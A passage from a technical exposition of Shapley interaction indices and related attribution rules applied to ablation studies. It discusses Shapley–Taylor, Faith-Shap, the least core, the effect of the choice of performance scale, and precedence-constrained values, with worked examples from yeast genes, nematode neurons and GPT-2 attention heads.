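They also measured how much each single ablation changed the correlations between neurons' activities. These changes were consistent with the damage from single ablations but not with the Shapley values. An experimenter who used the correlations as a check would therefore have become more confident in the single-ablation ranking, which misses the harmful input.

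### An index for pairs

To measure a dependence directly, fix a set S of other intact components and compare the four systems in which i and j are each intact or ablated:

Δᵢⱼv(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

This is the amount by which restoring j changes the marginal contribution of i. The Shapley interaction index is its average over all sets S that contain neither i nor j, with every size of S given the same total weight:

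I(i, j) = Σ [ s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼv(S), where s is the size of S.

Owen proposed the index for pairs, and Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, gave axioms for a version that covers sets of any size.

MSA has included a pairwise index since Keinan and colleagues introduced the method. Kaufman and colleagues define it with three Shapley values. They treat i and j as one compound component and compute its value, then subtract the value of i when j is permanently ablated and the value of j when i is permanently ablated. Each of these calculations involves n − 1 components, so each gives the same weight to a given set S of the others. The terms for S are

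[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] − [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

which simplifies to Δᵢⱼv(S). The MSA index is therefore the Shapley interaction index.

Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated the interaction for all pairs of connections, using 100 orderings instead of 1,000 to limit the computation. The self-connection and the input from −4 had the strongest positive interaction. They kept the pairs more than two standard deviations from the mean and searched these for Sprague effects, which they defined as cases where one connection lowers performance when the other is ablated and raises it when the other is intact. They admit that the cut-off is arbitrary. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, and about 58 of these would pass the cut-off if the values were normally distributed noise. They found the effects mostly among positive interactions, but their definition guarantees this, because a contribution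 can change from negative to positive only if the interaction is positive.

In terms of dividends, the index is

I(i, j) = Σ a(T)/(|T| − 1), summed over all sets T that contain both i and j.

For *RAD18* and *REV3* in the compact yeast function, this gives 0.26 + 0.20/2 + 0.15/2 = 0.435. No gene in that function contributes anything without *RAD18*, so 0.435 is also the Shapley value *REV3* would have if *RAD18* were always intact. The ordinary Shapley value of *REV3* is 0.247.

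### What the sign means

The interaction between two components is +1 if both are needed and −1 if either is enough. *An interaction index for multichoice games* describes the same contrast in decision models, where a positive index goes with behaviour like taking the minimum of two scores and a negative one with taking the maximum. The interaction index distinguishes the system that needs both components from its dual, which needs only one, even though the two have the same Shapley values, because taking the dual reverses the sign of every pair's interaction.

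The sign is harder to interpret when one component opposes another. The table adds two such systems. In one, B does harm unless A is intact, as with the self-connection (A) and the input from −4 (B). In the other, B prevents A from working.

| System | Neither intact | Only A | Only B | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | +1 |
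| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A restrains a harmful B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | −½ | +1 |
| B blocks A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | −½ | −1 |

Fakhar and Hilgetag call a positive interaction "net-synergy" and say that the self-connection and the input contribute much more jointly than the sum of their separate contributions. This is true by their definition, but the network plays just as well with both connections removed, so the pair is not jointly necessary. The two Shapley values and the interaction together are enough to tell all four systems apart.

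In the nematode data, the neuron pairs ASE and ASH resemble the last system. Kaufman and colleagues found a negative interaction between them in three of the four attractant tasks (serotonin, biotin and cAMP). ASE contributes most to finding every attractant, ASH has a negative contribution, and each contributes less when the other is intact. The two are not substitutes, although the paper elsewhere describes negative interactions as functional overlap. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that ASE and ASH suppress each other, and predict that ASE will counteract the avoidance of toxins, in which ASH is probably very active.

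This result needs more caution than the contributions. Most entries in the table are predictions from a model that explained 65% to 80% of the variance in held-out measurements. If all 256 entries had independent errors of equal size, the error of a pair's interaction would be about 1.6 times that of a Shapley value. Errors from a fitted predictor are unlikely to be independent, so the actual ratio could be higher or lower.

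Comparing losses instead of performances reverses the sign of the interaction. If two components are both needed, ablating either one or both lowers performance by 1, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the single losses. If the two components are redundant, each single loss is 0 and the joint loss is 1. Gong and colleagues found the redundant pattern in GPT-2-small. The losses from ablating the name movers and their backups one at a time summed to 0.67 logits, while ablating all eleven heads together produced a loss of 1.30.

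*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, interprets the signs the other way round. It compares the effect of ablating attention heads and selected neurons jointly to the sum of their separate effects, and treats a joint effect below the sum as redundancy. In the model AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806, or about 24%, below the sum. The effects of the two ablations overlap, but we would also expect overlap if the heads and neurons were successive steps of one process and both were needed.

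An interaction of zero can be misleading too. Suppose any two of three components are enough for full performance. With the third ablated, the first two are both needed, and their interaction is +1. With the third intact, either of the first two can replace the other, and their interaction is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these values, so every pair gets zero even though the system consists entirely of joint effects. The sign of an interaction can also change with the scale used to measure performance.

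### Why the axioms no longer give one answer

The Shapley interaction index supplements the Shapley values. Later researchers wanted a single set of numbers that divides the total among components and pairs. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends the Shapley axioms to such a set. Linearity and symmetry carry over. The dummy axiom gives zero to any pair that contains a dummy, and efficiency requires all the numbers, for components and pairs, to sum to v(N) − v(∅).

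These axioms do not determine a unique rule, so each index needs a further condition. If three components are all needed for a performance of 1, symmetry gives each component the same number x and each pair the same number y. Efficiency then requires 3x + 3y = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. Without pairs, the equation would be 3x = 1, and each component would get its Shapley value. Giving every component its Shapley value and every pair zero would satisfy all four extended axioms.

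| Index | Efficient? | Further condition | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | No | Recursion | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | Yes | Interaction distribution | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Best fit | −1/6 | 1/2 |

The recursion condition sets the interaction of i and j equal to the Shapley value of i when j is always intact minus its value when j is always ablated. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) consider this less natural than the original axioms and object that the resulting index is not efficient. The condition seems natural enough for ablation experiments, because an experimenter studying two components would want to know how ablating one changes the Shapley value of the other. The lack of efficiency matters if the interactions are to be added up. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that when n components are all needed for a performance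 of 1, the interactions of all pairs sum to n/2.

The Shapley–Taylor index keeps efficiency but replaces recursion with a rule about joint effects. If the analysis stops at pairs, no part of a joint effect may go to a single component. A component's value is then v({i}) − v(∅), its effect when everything else is ablated, and the dividend of every set of two or more components is split equally among the pairs inside it. One can also compute a pair's value by restoring components in random order, taking Δᵢⱼv at the set restored before both i and j, and averaging over the orders.

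Tsai and colleagues instead choose numbers for the components and pairs that best predict the entries of the table. In their index, Faith-Shap, the prediction for each entry is v(∅) plus the numbers of the intact components and intact pairs. The predictions must match v(∅) and v(N) exactly. Elsewhere, the index minimizes the squared errors, using the same weights that produce the Shapley value when there are no pair terms. They prove that Faith-Shap is the only index of this best-fit type that satisfies all four extended axioms.

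For the yeast genes, the three indices give the following values.

| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAD18* and *REV3* | 0.435 | 0.377 | 0.435 |
| *RAD18* and *RAD24* | 0.320 | 0.270 | 0.320 |
| *RAD18* and *ELG1* | 0.245 | 0.203 | 0.245 |
| *REV3* and *RAD24* | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| *REV3* and *ELG1* | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| *RAD24* and *ELG1* | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
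| Sum of the pairs | 1.225 | 1.000 | 1.225 |
| *RAD18* on its own | 0.425 (its Shapley value) | 0 | −0.075 |

The Shapley–Taylor values for pairs sum to 1 because no gene restores any survival alone. Faith-Shap agrees with the Shapley interaction index on the pairs only because the function has no joint effects of more than three genes. Each pair would get 3/10 of a four-gene dividend under Faith-Shap, 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index and 1/6 under Shapley–Taylor.

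Faith-Shap gives *RAD18* −0.075, although restoring *RAD18* alone does no harm. The number corrects for pair terms that would otherwise sum to more than 1, so a biologist should not read it as an effect of the gene. Shapley–Taylor gives the correct zero, but it relies on systems with almost no working components, which makes it more sensitive to v(∅). If v(∅) rises by δ, each component's own number falls by δ, whereas its Shapley value falls by only δ/n.

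Tsai and colleagues give an example in which this reliance misleads. Eleven people each add 1 to a payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because its members may not cooperate, but the payoff is zero unless at least two people take part. Apart from that threshold, every pair interacts negatively. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091 and each person 0.95. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair +0.1, because no one achieves anything alone and the pairs must account for the whole payoff of 5.5.

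Faith-Shap can also miss joint effects. If any two of three components are enough to produce the outcome, it gives each component 1/3 and each pair zero, as if the components' contributions added up. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each component zero, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider more reasonable.

An experimenter who uses an efficient index can still rank the components. Splitting each pair's number equally between its members produces one number per component. This rule satisfies the four original axioms, so by the uniqueness theorem it must be the Shapley value. For *RAD18*, half the sum of its Shapley–Taylor pair numbers is 0.85/2 = 0.425, and the Faith-Shap numbers give −0.075 + 1.000/2 = 0.425. The two indices therefore break down the same Shapley value differently.

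### Synergy among attention heads

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to attention heads, with rather different performance functions. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses actual ablations of ten GPT-2 heads on the name-completion task. The researchers ran all 1,024 combinations of heads with five sets of prompts, replacing each ablated head's output with its average. They scored synergy and redundancy separately so that the two could not cancel out as they do when any two of three components are enough.

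The strongest synergy was between induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, and S-inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name. These pairs averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. Pairs of S-inhibition heads averaged 0.200 for synergy and 0.039 for redundancy. Three heads had almost no effect when ablated alone but substantial synergy in pairs.

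The study covers one small model, one task, and heads that other researchers had already linked to that task. Its performance function is the negative of the logit difference between the names, so higher values mean worse answers. Reversing the sign of v reverses the sign of every pair's interaction, so "synergy" in this study may not mean that both heads are needed for a good answer. Removing a head that has a backup would also have little effect, while removing both would have a large one.

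Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, measures synergy without ablating any heads. Bouchaffra recorded which positions each head in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama attended to most on 500 maths problems. The performance function is based on the joint entropy of these records, a measure of how varied they are. The dividend of a pair is its mutual information, or how much one head's record reveals about the other's. All pairs had positive dividends and all triples had negative ones, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among three heads.

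These values may have a simpler explanation. Nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer had a dividend of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest entropy possible with 500 examples. A head reaches this maximum if its record is different for every example. Any two such heads would have a pair dividend of 6.215, and any three would have a triple dividend of −6.215, even if the heads were unrelated. The reported triple in GPT-2, at −5.403, includes a head with lower entropy and is consistent with this explanation. With so few examples, the results give little evidence of redundancy.

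Bouchaffra also pruned GPT-2 using scores based on these dividends. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when random heads were removed. At pruning rates up to about 12%, random removal was sometimes better. The scores may have some practical use, but the comparison does not test whether the heads interact.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) also measures synergy from recorded activity but tests it by intervention. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of attention heads reduced performance on maths problems much more than adding it to random heads, and noise in the most redundant heads did the least damage. So synergy in recorded activity can help identify important heads. But the experiment disrupted each group as a whole, so the synergistic heads might have been more important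 individually.

### Whether the extra numbers are worth it

A full account of the interactions among n components needs 2ⁿ terms, and even the number of pairs grows quickly, from 171 for nineteen neurons to 523,776 for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers have therefore turned to indices limited to small sets, as *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) recounts. Another approach, which *ProxySPEX* (2025) applies to the same model's attention heads, is to assume that few interactions are large and search for those. On questions about US history, interactions accounted for a markedly larger part of its fitted function in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

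Someone who only wants to find the important heads may not need to measure interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates one number per head and ignores interactions. The researchers used 300 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads for those most important to maths. Ablating the top five reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the five that ProxySPEX found by searching 96 heads with 500 evaluations. However, ProxySPEX's developers had used 5,000 evaluations, ten times as many, for a search of that size.

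*Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses interactions to calculate an alternative to the Shapley value that is still a single number per component. It shows that a component's Shapley value equals the effect of restoring it to the fully ablated system plus a weighted sum of its interactions with each of the others. Redundancy makes some of these interactions negative, which lowers the value of components that have a large effect on their own. The paper's rule therefore drops all negative interactions, so two redundant components get 1 each instead of ½, and the rule no longer satisfies efficiency.

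The rule works less well for opposition. Where B blocks A, the rule raises A's score from ½ to 1 and B's from −½ to 0, so B looks irrelevant even though it abolishes performance whenever it is intact. The rule could hide the suppression by ASH in the worm data in the same way. Chang and colleagues recognize this danger and advise treating negative interactions carefully where a fall in the output is meaningful.

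Pair interactions are most useful for explaining a surprising Shapley value. Fakhar and Hilgetag first found the strongly negative Shapley value of the input from −4, then the self-connection that this input interacted with, and finally the mechanism in the neurons' activity. Limiting the pairwise analysis to components with large positive or negative Shapley values would have taken much less computation and would still have found this pair. But it would miss a component whose helpful and harmful effects cancel out, so the analysis should also include components whose marginal contributions vary widely.

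## Additivity and the choice of performance measure

Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom each concern a single performance function, whereas additivity concerns the sum of two. Kumar and colleagues consider the sum of two games "not especially meaningful". They cite Osborne and Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls additivity mathematically convenient but "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. Whether this criticism applies to ablation experiments depends on how the experimenter measures performance.

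### When a sum of performances means something

Accuracy is an average over test inputs, so it is a sum of performance functions, one for each input. Additivity then requires a neuron's contribution to accuracy to be the average of its contributions on the individual inputs. An experimenter can therefore break the contribution down by type of input. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit and colleagues did this for small networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks trained without regularization (a penalty on large weights), some neurons helped with certain digits and harmed others. A neuron's value for overall accuracy combines these opposing effects, and additivity guarantees that the digit-level values account for it exactly.

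Dixit and colleagues extend the idea to outputs with many coordinates. They let V(S) be the whole output of the ablated network, such as an image, and apply the Shapley formula to each coordinate separately. The result, which they call a Shapley mode, is a contribution map of the same shape as the output. For a network that generates faces, they computed a map for each of 1,987 filters, showing how much the filter adds to every pixel and colour channel of 32 faces. The three filters in the last layer produced red, green and blue.

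Because of additivity, these maps also give each filter's contribution to any weighted sum of the pixels. For example, a filter's contribution to the average brightness of the mouth is the average of its map over the mouth, so no new ablations are needed. This holds exactly even when the maps are estimates, as long as every pixel's estimate uses the same sampled orderings.

The maps do not give the filters' contributions to quantities that depend nonlinearly on the pixels. Suppose a pixel should have a brightness of 1, and each of two filters adds 1 to it. Both filters have a mode of 1 at that pixel. But if performance is minus the squared error, whichever filter is restored first removes the error and the other brings it back, so both have a Shapley value of 0.

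Pass-or-fail scores cause a similar problem. Suppose component A is needed for one task and B for another. If performance is the number of tasks passed, each component has a Shapley value of 1 and they do not interact. If the system must pass both tasks to count as working, each has a Shapley value of ½ and their interaction is +1. This synergy comes entirely from how the experimenter combined the tasks.

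Ratios preserve additivity if the denominator is fixed, as in the yeast data, where survival is measured relative to the unmodified strain. The denominator of an F1 score changes with each ablation, so the F1 score for two datasets together is generally not the average of their separate scores. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so contributions to perplexity do not add up across texts of equal length, although contributions to the loss do.

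Even when a sum makes sense, its terms need comparable units. Dixit and colleagues scored a language model's arithmetic by edit distance, which counts the characters that need changing, because squared error would penalize a wrong leading digit far more than a wrong final one. Being off by one in the millions digit gives a squared error of 10¹², compared with 1 for the last digit. Under squared error, the components' values would mostly reflect their effects on leading digits.

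### The scale decides whether components interact

Suppose each of two components halves a system's error. The error is 1 with both ablated, 0.5 with only one intact, and 0.25 with both intact. The table shows these measurements on three scales.

| Performance measure | Neither intact | One intact | Both intact | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − error | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| −log₂(error) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
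| 1/error | 1 | 2 | 4 | +1 |

The components appear partly redundant on the first scale, independent on the second and synergistic on the third, although all three scales rank the four systems in the same order. The axioms apply to each scale separately and give no reason to prefer one of them.

The same thing happens in the compact yeast function. In a strain with *RAD18* and *REV3* intact, survival is 0.26 with neither *RAD24* nor *ELG1*, 0.63 with only *RAD24*, 0.53 with only *ELG1*, and 1 with both. *RAD24* therefore adds 0.37 when *ELG1* is missing and 0.47 when it is intact, which suggests synergy. But it multiplies survival by 2.4 in the first case and 1.9 in the second, so the interaction is negative on a logarithmic scale.

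*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026), a study of how several sources jointly carry information, gives an even starker example, in which an AND gate can have an interaction on the probability scale but none on the logit scale. If the logit of success is −30 with neither component intact, −10 with one and 10 with both, each component always adds 20 to the logit. Yet the probability of success is almost 1 with both intact and almost 0 otherwise.

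Changing the scale of the performance measure cannot remove every interaction. If a component improves performance in one context and harms it in another, it still does so under any increasing transformation of the measure, so a Sprague effect remains.

The scale can also affect the ranking of components. Suppose a system has three components. Component 1 achieves a performance of 0.01 alone and 0.9 with component 3, while component 2 achieves 0.1 alone and 0.7 with component 3. Component 1 then has the higher Shapley value on the raw scale, but component 2 does on a logarithmic scale.

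An experimenter therefore has to justify the choice of scale by the purpose of the measurements. If independent steps each let through a fraction of the cells, their effects multiply, so they add on a logarithmic scale. But an experimenter who wants to know how many cells survive needs the raw scale. The full yeast table also can't be put on a logarithmic scale, because every strain without *RAD18* has a survival of zero.

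### Different games with the same Shapley values

Li and colleagues raise an objection that applies even when adding performance functions makes sense. Under an additive rule, adding a game whose Shapley values are all zero never changes the result, however large that game is. For five genes, these games form a 27-dimensional subspace of the 32-dimensional space of all games.

Most of this space is built from games worth 1 when exactly one member of a given set is intact and 0 otherwise. The first member restored adds 1, the second removes it, and the rest change nothing, so each member's average contribution is zero. The pixel with two filters is one such game, apart from a constant.

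Li and colleagues measure the harm with the inclusion AUC, or area under the curve. Starting from the fully ablated system, restore the components in order of rank, highest first, and add up the performances after each step:

AUC = v({first}) + v({first, second}) + … + v(N).

A high total means that the top-ranked components quickly restore performance. For the four genes in the compact yeast function, the Shapley ranking gives 0 + 0.26 + 0.63 + 1 = 1.89, the highest total possible.

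Their theorem concerns systems with at least three components, with all possible rankings divided into two or more groups. It shows that, for any game and any group, one can add another game to the first that leaves the Shapley values unchanged but moves all the best rankings into that group.

The proof uses the exactly-one games as building blocks. A ranking's AUC on a combination of these blocks is a weighted sum of their sizes, and rankings differ only in how they assign the same set of weights to the blocks. If the sizes are set equal to one ranking's weights, that ranking gets the highest AUC, because a list has a larger dot product with itself than with any different arrangement of it. Adding a large enough multiple of this combination to the original game outweighs any preference in that game. With three components, a ranking and its reverse have the same arrangement of weights. Each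 ranking has its own arrangement when there are four or more, so the construction can make any ranking the only best one, including the reverse of the Shapley ranking.

Li and colleagues also found a four-player example by random search, with performances ranging from −10 to 9. The table shows the Shapley values and AUC totals calculated from their two games.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Shapley ranking | Its AUC | Best AUC |
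|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | −5.00 | −3.67 | −0.33 | 2.00 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second game | 5.25 | 0.42 | −2.42 | −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum | 0.25 | −3.25 | −2.75 | −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 |

The Shapley ranking is the best possible for each game but the worst possible for their sum. Li and colleagues attribute this to adding up contributions, but measuring the summed performance directly would give the same Shapley values and the same bad ranking. The ranking is bad because it places player 1 first and player 4 second, although performance with only these two intact is −16, the lowest in the table. Shapley values give each player a single number, so they cannot represent the fact that two useful players work badly together.

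Both results are about ranking components to select some of them. They do not show that a Shapley value is wrong as an average marginal contribution. Every attribution rule loses information, but under additive rules, including all semivalues, a change to the coalition values that leaves the attributions unchanged in one game does so in every game, and such changes can be arbitrarily large.

Real systems may not contain such changes. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) proves that if performance is an increasing function of an additive score, the best set of any given size consists of the components with the highest Shapley values. The two components that halve the error meet this condition, and so does the predictor that Aharonov-Barki and colleagues fitted to their ten-neuron network. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that accuracy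 approximately meets the condition when the training data mix normal and corrupted examples. Networks with Sprague effects do not meet it, because adding a component always moves an additive score in the same direction.

### Rules that give up additivity

The best-known alternative is the least core, which is based on whether a group of players would do better on their own. A set's shortfall is the performance its components achieve alone, relative to v(∅), minus their total credit. The least core consists of all efficient attributions that minimize the largest shortfall. Since there are often many of these, Li and colleagues use the egalitarian least core, the one whose credits have the smallest sum of squares. They prove that it satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, so of the four axioms it violates only additivity.

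For the compact yeast function, the egalitarian least core gives 0.25 each to *RAD18*, *REV3*, *RAD24* and *ELG1*, and zero to *CTF18*. With these credits no set of genes has a shortfall, and equal shares have the smallest sum of squares. The credits therefore do not reflect any difference between the four genes, although knocking out *RAD18* eliminates survival and knocking out *ELG1* reduces it by only 0.37.

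An example in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) shows both the strength and the weakness of the rule. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors add 5 each. A bonus of 60 is added if all the useful players are present and both distractors are absent. The Shapley value gives each distractor +3, because adding a distractor cancels the bonus in only one context. The egalitarian least core gives each distractor −10, but gives all four useful players the same 17.5. The nucleolus refines the least core by also minimizing the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on. It also gives each distractor −10, but gives the useful players 13.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 21.5.

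*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) gives conditions under which every attribution in the least core gives such a distractor less credit than a semivalue does. Roughly, the distractor must become less helpful as more of the other players are present, and the semivalue must give enough weight to small sets. But an experimenter can find this kind of harm without the least core, by ablating both distractors together, which raises performance from 50 to 100.

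The least core also depends on the worst set, which an experimenter may not have measured. Across 60 similar games, Kera and colleagues found that its egalitarian version identified distractors with an average precision of 1.00 when it used all combinations and 0.88 with a random tenth of them. The Shapley value's precision fell more, from 0.79 to 0.55.

Li and colleagues propose a second family of rules, which also gives up efficiency. These rules fit the same kind of additive approximation as the Banzhaf value, but minimize the sum of the errors raised to a power p instead of the sum of squared errors. A higher p gives more weight to the largest errors, and in the limit only the largest error counts. For every p above 1, including the limit, the rules satisfy symmetry and the dummy axiom, and never give a negative number to a component that never does harm. With more than two components,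 only the rule with p = 2, which is the Banzhaf value, is additive. The rule with p = 1 fails the dummy axiom. In one of their examples, it gives zero to a component that always adds 1.

They tested these rules on the input features of decision-tree models for 12 datasets, using the inclusion AUC, and compared them with eleven additive rules. These were the Banzhaf value and ten Beta Shapley values, including the Shapley value. A non-additive rule scored highest on ten datasets. The gains ranged from 0.3% to 40%, and no rule was best on every dataset. The rule with p = 5 beat all eleven additive rules on eight datasets, and the egalitarian least core did so on five.

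Tests on training data also give mixed results. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) reports that removing the examples that the least core ranked highest usually damaged a model more than removing those that the Shapley value ranked highest, but one experiment had the opposite result. None of these comparisons used neurons, genes or attention heads.

### What a critic of additivity must also reject

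Young's theorem derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and marginality, without assuming additivity. Rejecting additivity is therefore not enough to avoid the Shapley value, or its failure to distinguish between games that give every component the same value. A critic must also reject one of Young's conditions.

The egalitarian least core is efficient and symmetric, so it must violate marginality. In the yeast example that illustrated Young's proof, deleting the terms without *REV3* left the gene's Shapley value unchanged. Under the egalitarian least core, the same deletion lowers the gene's allocation from 0.25 to 0.153.

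The norm-based rules already give up efficiency, so they could in principle keep marginality, but the rule that minimizes the largest error does not. Suppose performance is 1 when components 1 and 2 are both intact, and 0 otherwise. This rule gives component 1 a value of 0.5. If performance also rises by 4 when components 2 and 3 are both intact, component 1 gets 1, although its marginal contributions do not change.

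This is a serious drawback when measuring what a component does. It matters less when selecting components, where the best choice depends on how the candidates work together. But an experimenter who can run any ablation could make that selection by comparing the candidate sets directly, instead of ranking components by a single number.

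## Components that act in a causal order

A table of ablation results does not show which components act first. Suppose component A sends a signal to component B, and only B drives the output. Ablating either one stops the system, so performance is 1 with both intact and 0 otherwise. The table would be the same if B sent the signal and A drove the output. The symmetry axiom gives each component ½ of the credit, as it does for any two jointly necessary components.

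A's share may seem too large, because A affects the output only through B, or too small, because B merely passes on what A sends. The table already includes A's effect through B, because B receives no signal when A is ablated. A's total effect on the intact system is therefore 1. Its direct effect, measured by ablating A while holding B's activity at its normal level, is 0. The total effect is the right measure for predicting the damage if A fails, while the direct effect is more useful for finding the component that produces the output. The Shapley value averages total effects, and changing the weights in that average does not turn them into direct effects.

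The Shapley formula averages over every order in which the components could be restored, including those that restore B before A. The order of restoration determines only which other components are intact when A is restored, not the order in which the components act. Once both are restored, A still feeds B. Several researchers have nevertheless proposed restricting the formula to orders that match the causal order, which can change the values considerably.

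### The yeast genes in different orders

*RAD18* presumably acts before *REV3* in the repair process that Kaufman and colleagues describe, because the cell modifies the clamp before it swaps polymerases. The table shows the average marginal contributions calculated from the compact yeast function when the average includes only certain orders of return.

| Orders that count | *RAD18* | *REV3* | *RAD24* | *ELG1* |
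|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.425 | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.143 |
| *RAD18* before *REV3* | 0.113 | 0.493 | 0.222 | 0.172 |
| *RAD18* before all others | 0 | 0.435 | 0.320 | 0.245 |
| *REV3* before *RAD18* | 0.737 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.115 |
| *RAD18* after all others | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A set's dividend goes to whichever member returns last. *RAD18* is in every term, so it gets everything if it returns last and nothing if it returns first. Requiring only that it return before *REV3* lowers its rank among the four genes from first to last.

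If two components are redundant, the first to return gets all the credit. Returning early therefore raises the credit of a component that has substitutes and lowers the credit of one that works only together with others.

### Constraints on the orders or on the game

Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, studied players who can join only after certain others. The user supplies a partial order, which fixes who comes first in some pairs of players. The rule averages marginal contributions over all the orders that respect these constraints, counting each order equally. The second and third rows of the table are examples. Efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom still hold, because they hold within each single order, but symmetry does not. Instead, the members of a set share its dividend in proportion to how often each comes last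 among them in these orders. *RAD18* can therefore get zero without being a dummy.

One can also keep all the orders and put the constraints into the game. The permission value, due to Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, assumes that a player contributes nothing until its superiors are present, and then takes the ordinary Shapley value. Faigle and Kern describe the models behind the two rules as formally similar, but the resulting values as fundamentally different. Among the yeast genes, if *RAD18* is the superior of all the others, the constraint leaves the game unchanged, because the others already contribute nothing without *RAD18*. *RAD18* therefore keeps its Shapley value of 0.425, whereas Faigle and Kern's rule gives it zero. Ablation imposes this kind of constraint physically, since a component that depends on a missing input stops working.

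The Myerson value, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1977, also changes the game. It assumes that players can cooperate only through a given network of links. If a set of players splits into unconnected pieces, its worth in the modified game is the sum of what the pieces can achieve separately. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this modified game. It is the only rule under which the members of each connected piece of the whole network share exactly what that piece can achieve, and deleting a link changes the values of the two players it joins by the same amount.

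Relative to the original v, the Myerson value violates the dummy axiom and symmetry. Suppose A and B are linked only through M, and performance is 1 whenever A and B are both intact. M is a dummy in v, but in the modified game performance is 1 only when all three are intact, so each gets ⅓. This correction is unnecessary in an ablation experiment, because if M carried the signal, ablating it would have stopped the system and v would already reflect this. If the system keeps working without M, the assumed network must be missing a route. The network could help to predict results for unmeasured combinations, but it should not override measured results.

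In all these rules, performance depends only on which components are intact. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* also allows performance to depend on the order in which the components joined. This could matter for a brain that partly recovers between two lesions, because its final performance may depend on which region was damaged first.

A recent rule adds weights to the constraints. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, give each player i a weight λᵢ and make the probability of an order R proportional to

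∏ λ(rₜ)/λ̄ₜ, multiplied over all positions t,

where rₜ is the player in position t. To find λ̄ₜ, take the first t players and average the weights of those that the constraints would allow to come last among them. Players with larger weights therefore tend to come later. With equal weights every factor is 1, which gives Faigle and Kern's rule.

The priority-aware value also gives up symmetry. Lee and colleagues call one of its axioms maximal support. If success requires every member of a set that respects the constraints, only members with no successor in the set get credit. This makes some sense for their main application, training data that others have copied or reused, because an original keeps its credit if its copies come last. In their tests with handwritten digits, the ordinary Shapley value gave copies too much credit, and the constraints shifted credit to the originals. But the same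 axiom guarantees a value of zero for a gene like *RAD18*, which has every other gene as a successor.

### Causes and effects among input features

The best-known order-based rule comes from work on explaining predictions. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that symmetry hides causal relationships in the data. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information and must share the credit equally, although a user might want all of it to go to the cause. Their rule lets the user choose any probability distribution over the orders. The user can emphasize root causes by using only orders in which known causes come before their effects, or immediate causes by using only orders in which they come after.

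Frye and colleagues write that efficiency, linearity and the zero case of the dummy axiom characterize these averages. But those three conditions also allow negative weights, such as a weight of 2 on one order and −1 on another. As Lee and colleagues note, Robert Weber's 1988 theorem also requires monotonicity, which rules out negative weights.

The performance function matters as much as the order. Frye and colleagues define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, so v(S) also reflects the information those features carry about the others. They tested the rule on a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. When age, sex, native country and race had to precede the other eight features, the attribution to sex rose from relatively small to the largest. Sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and it gets credit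 for that information because it enters before them.

They used the reverse order to test for discrimination in simulated college admissions. Gender entered after the choice of department, so its value measured only what gender added once the department was known. This value vanished when the whole difference in admission rates came from the choice of department, but not when men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Overall admission rates were similar in the two cases, at 62% for men and 38% for women in the first and 64% and 36% in the second.

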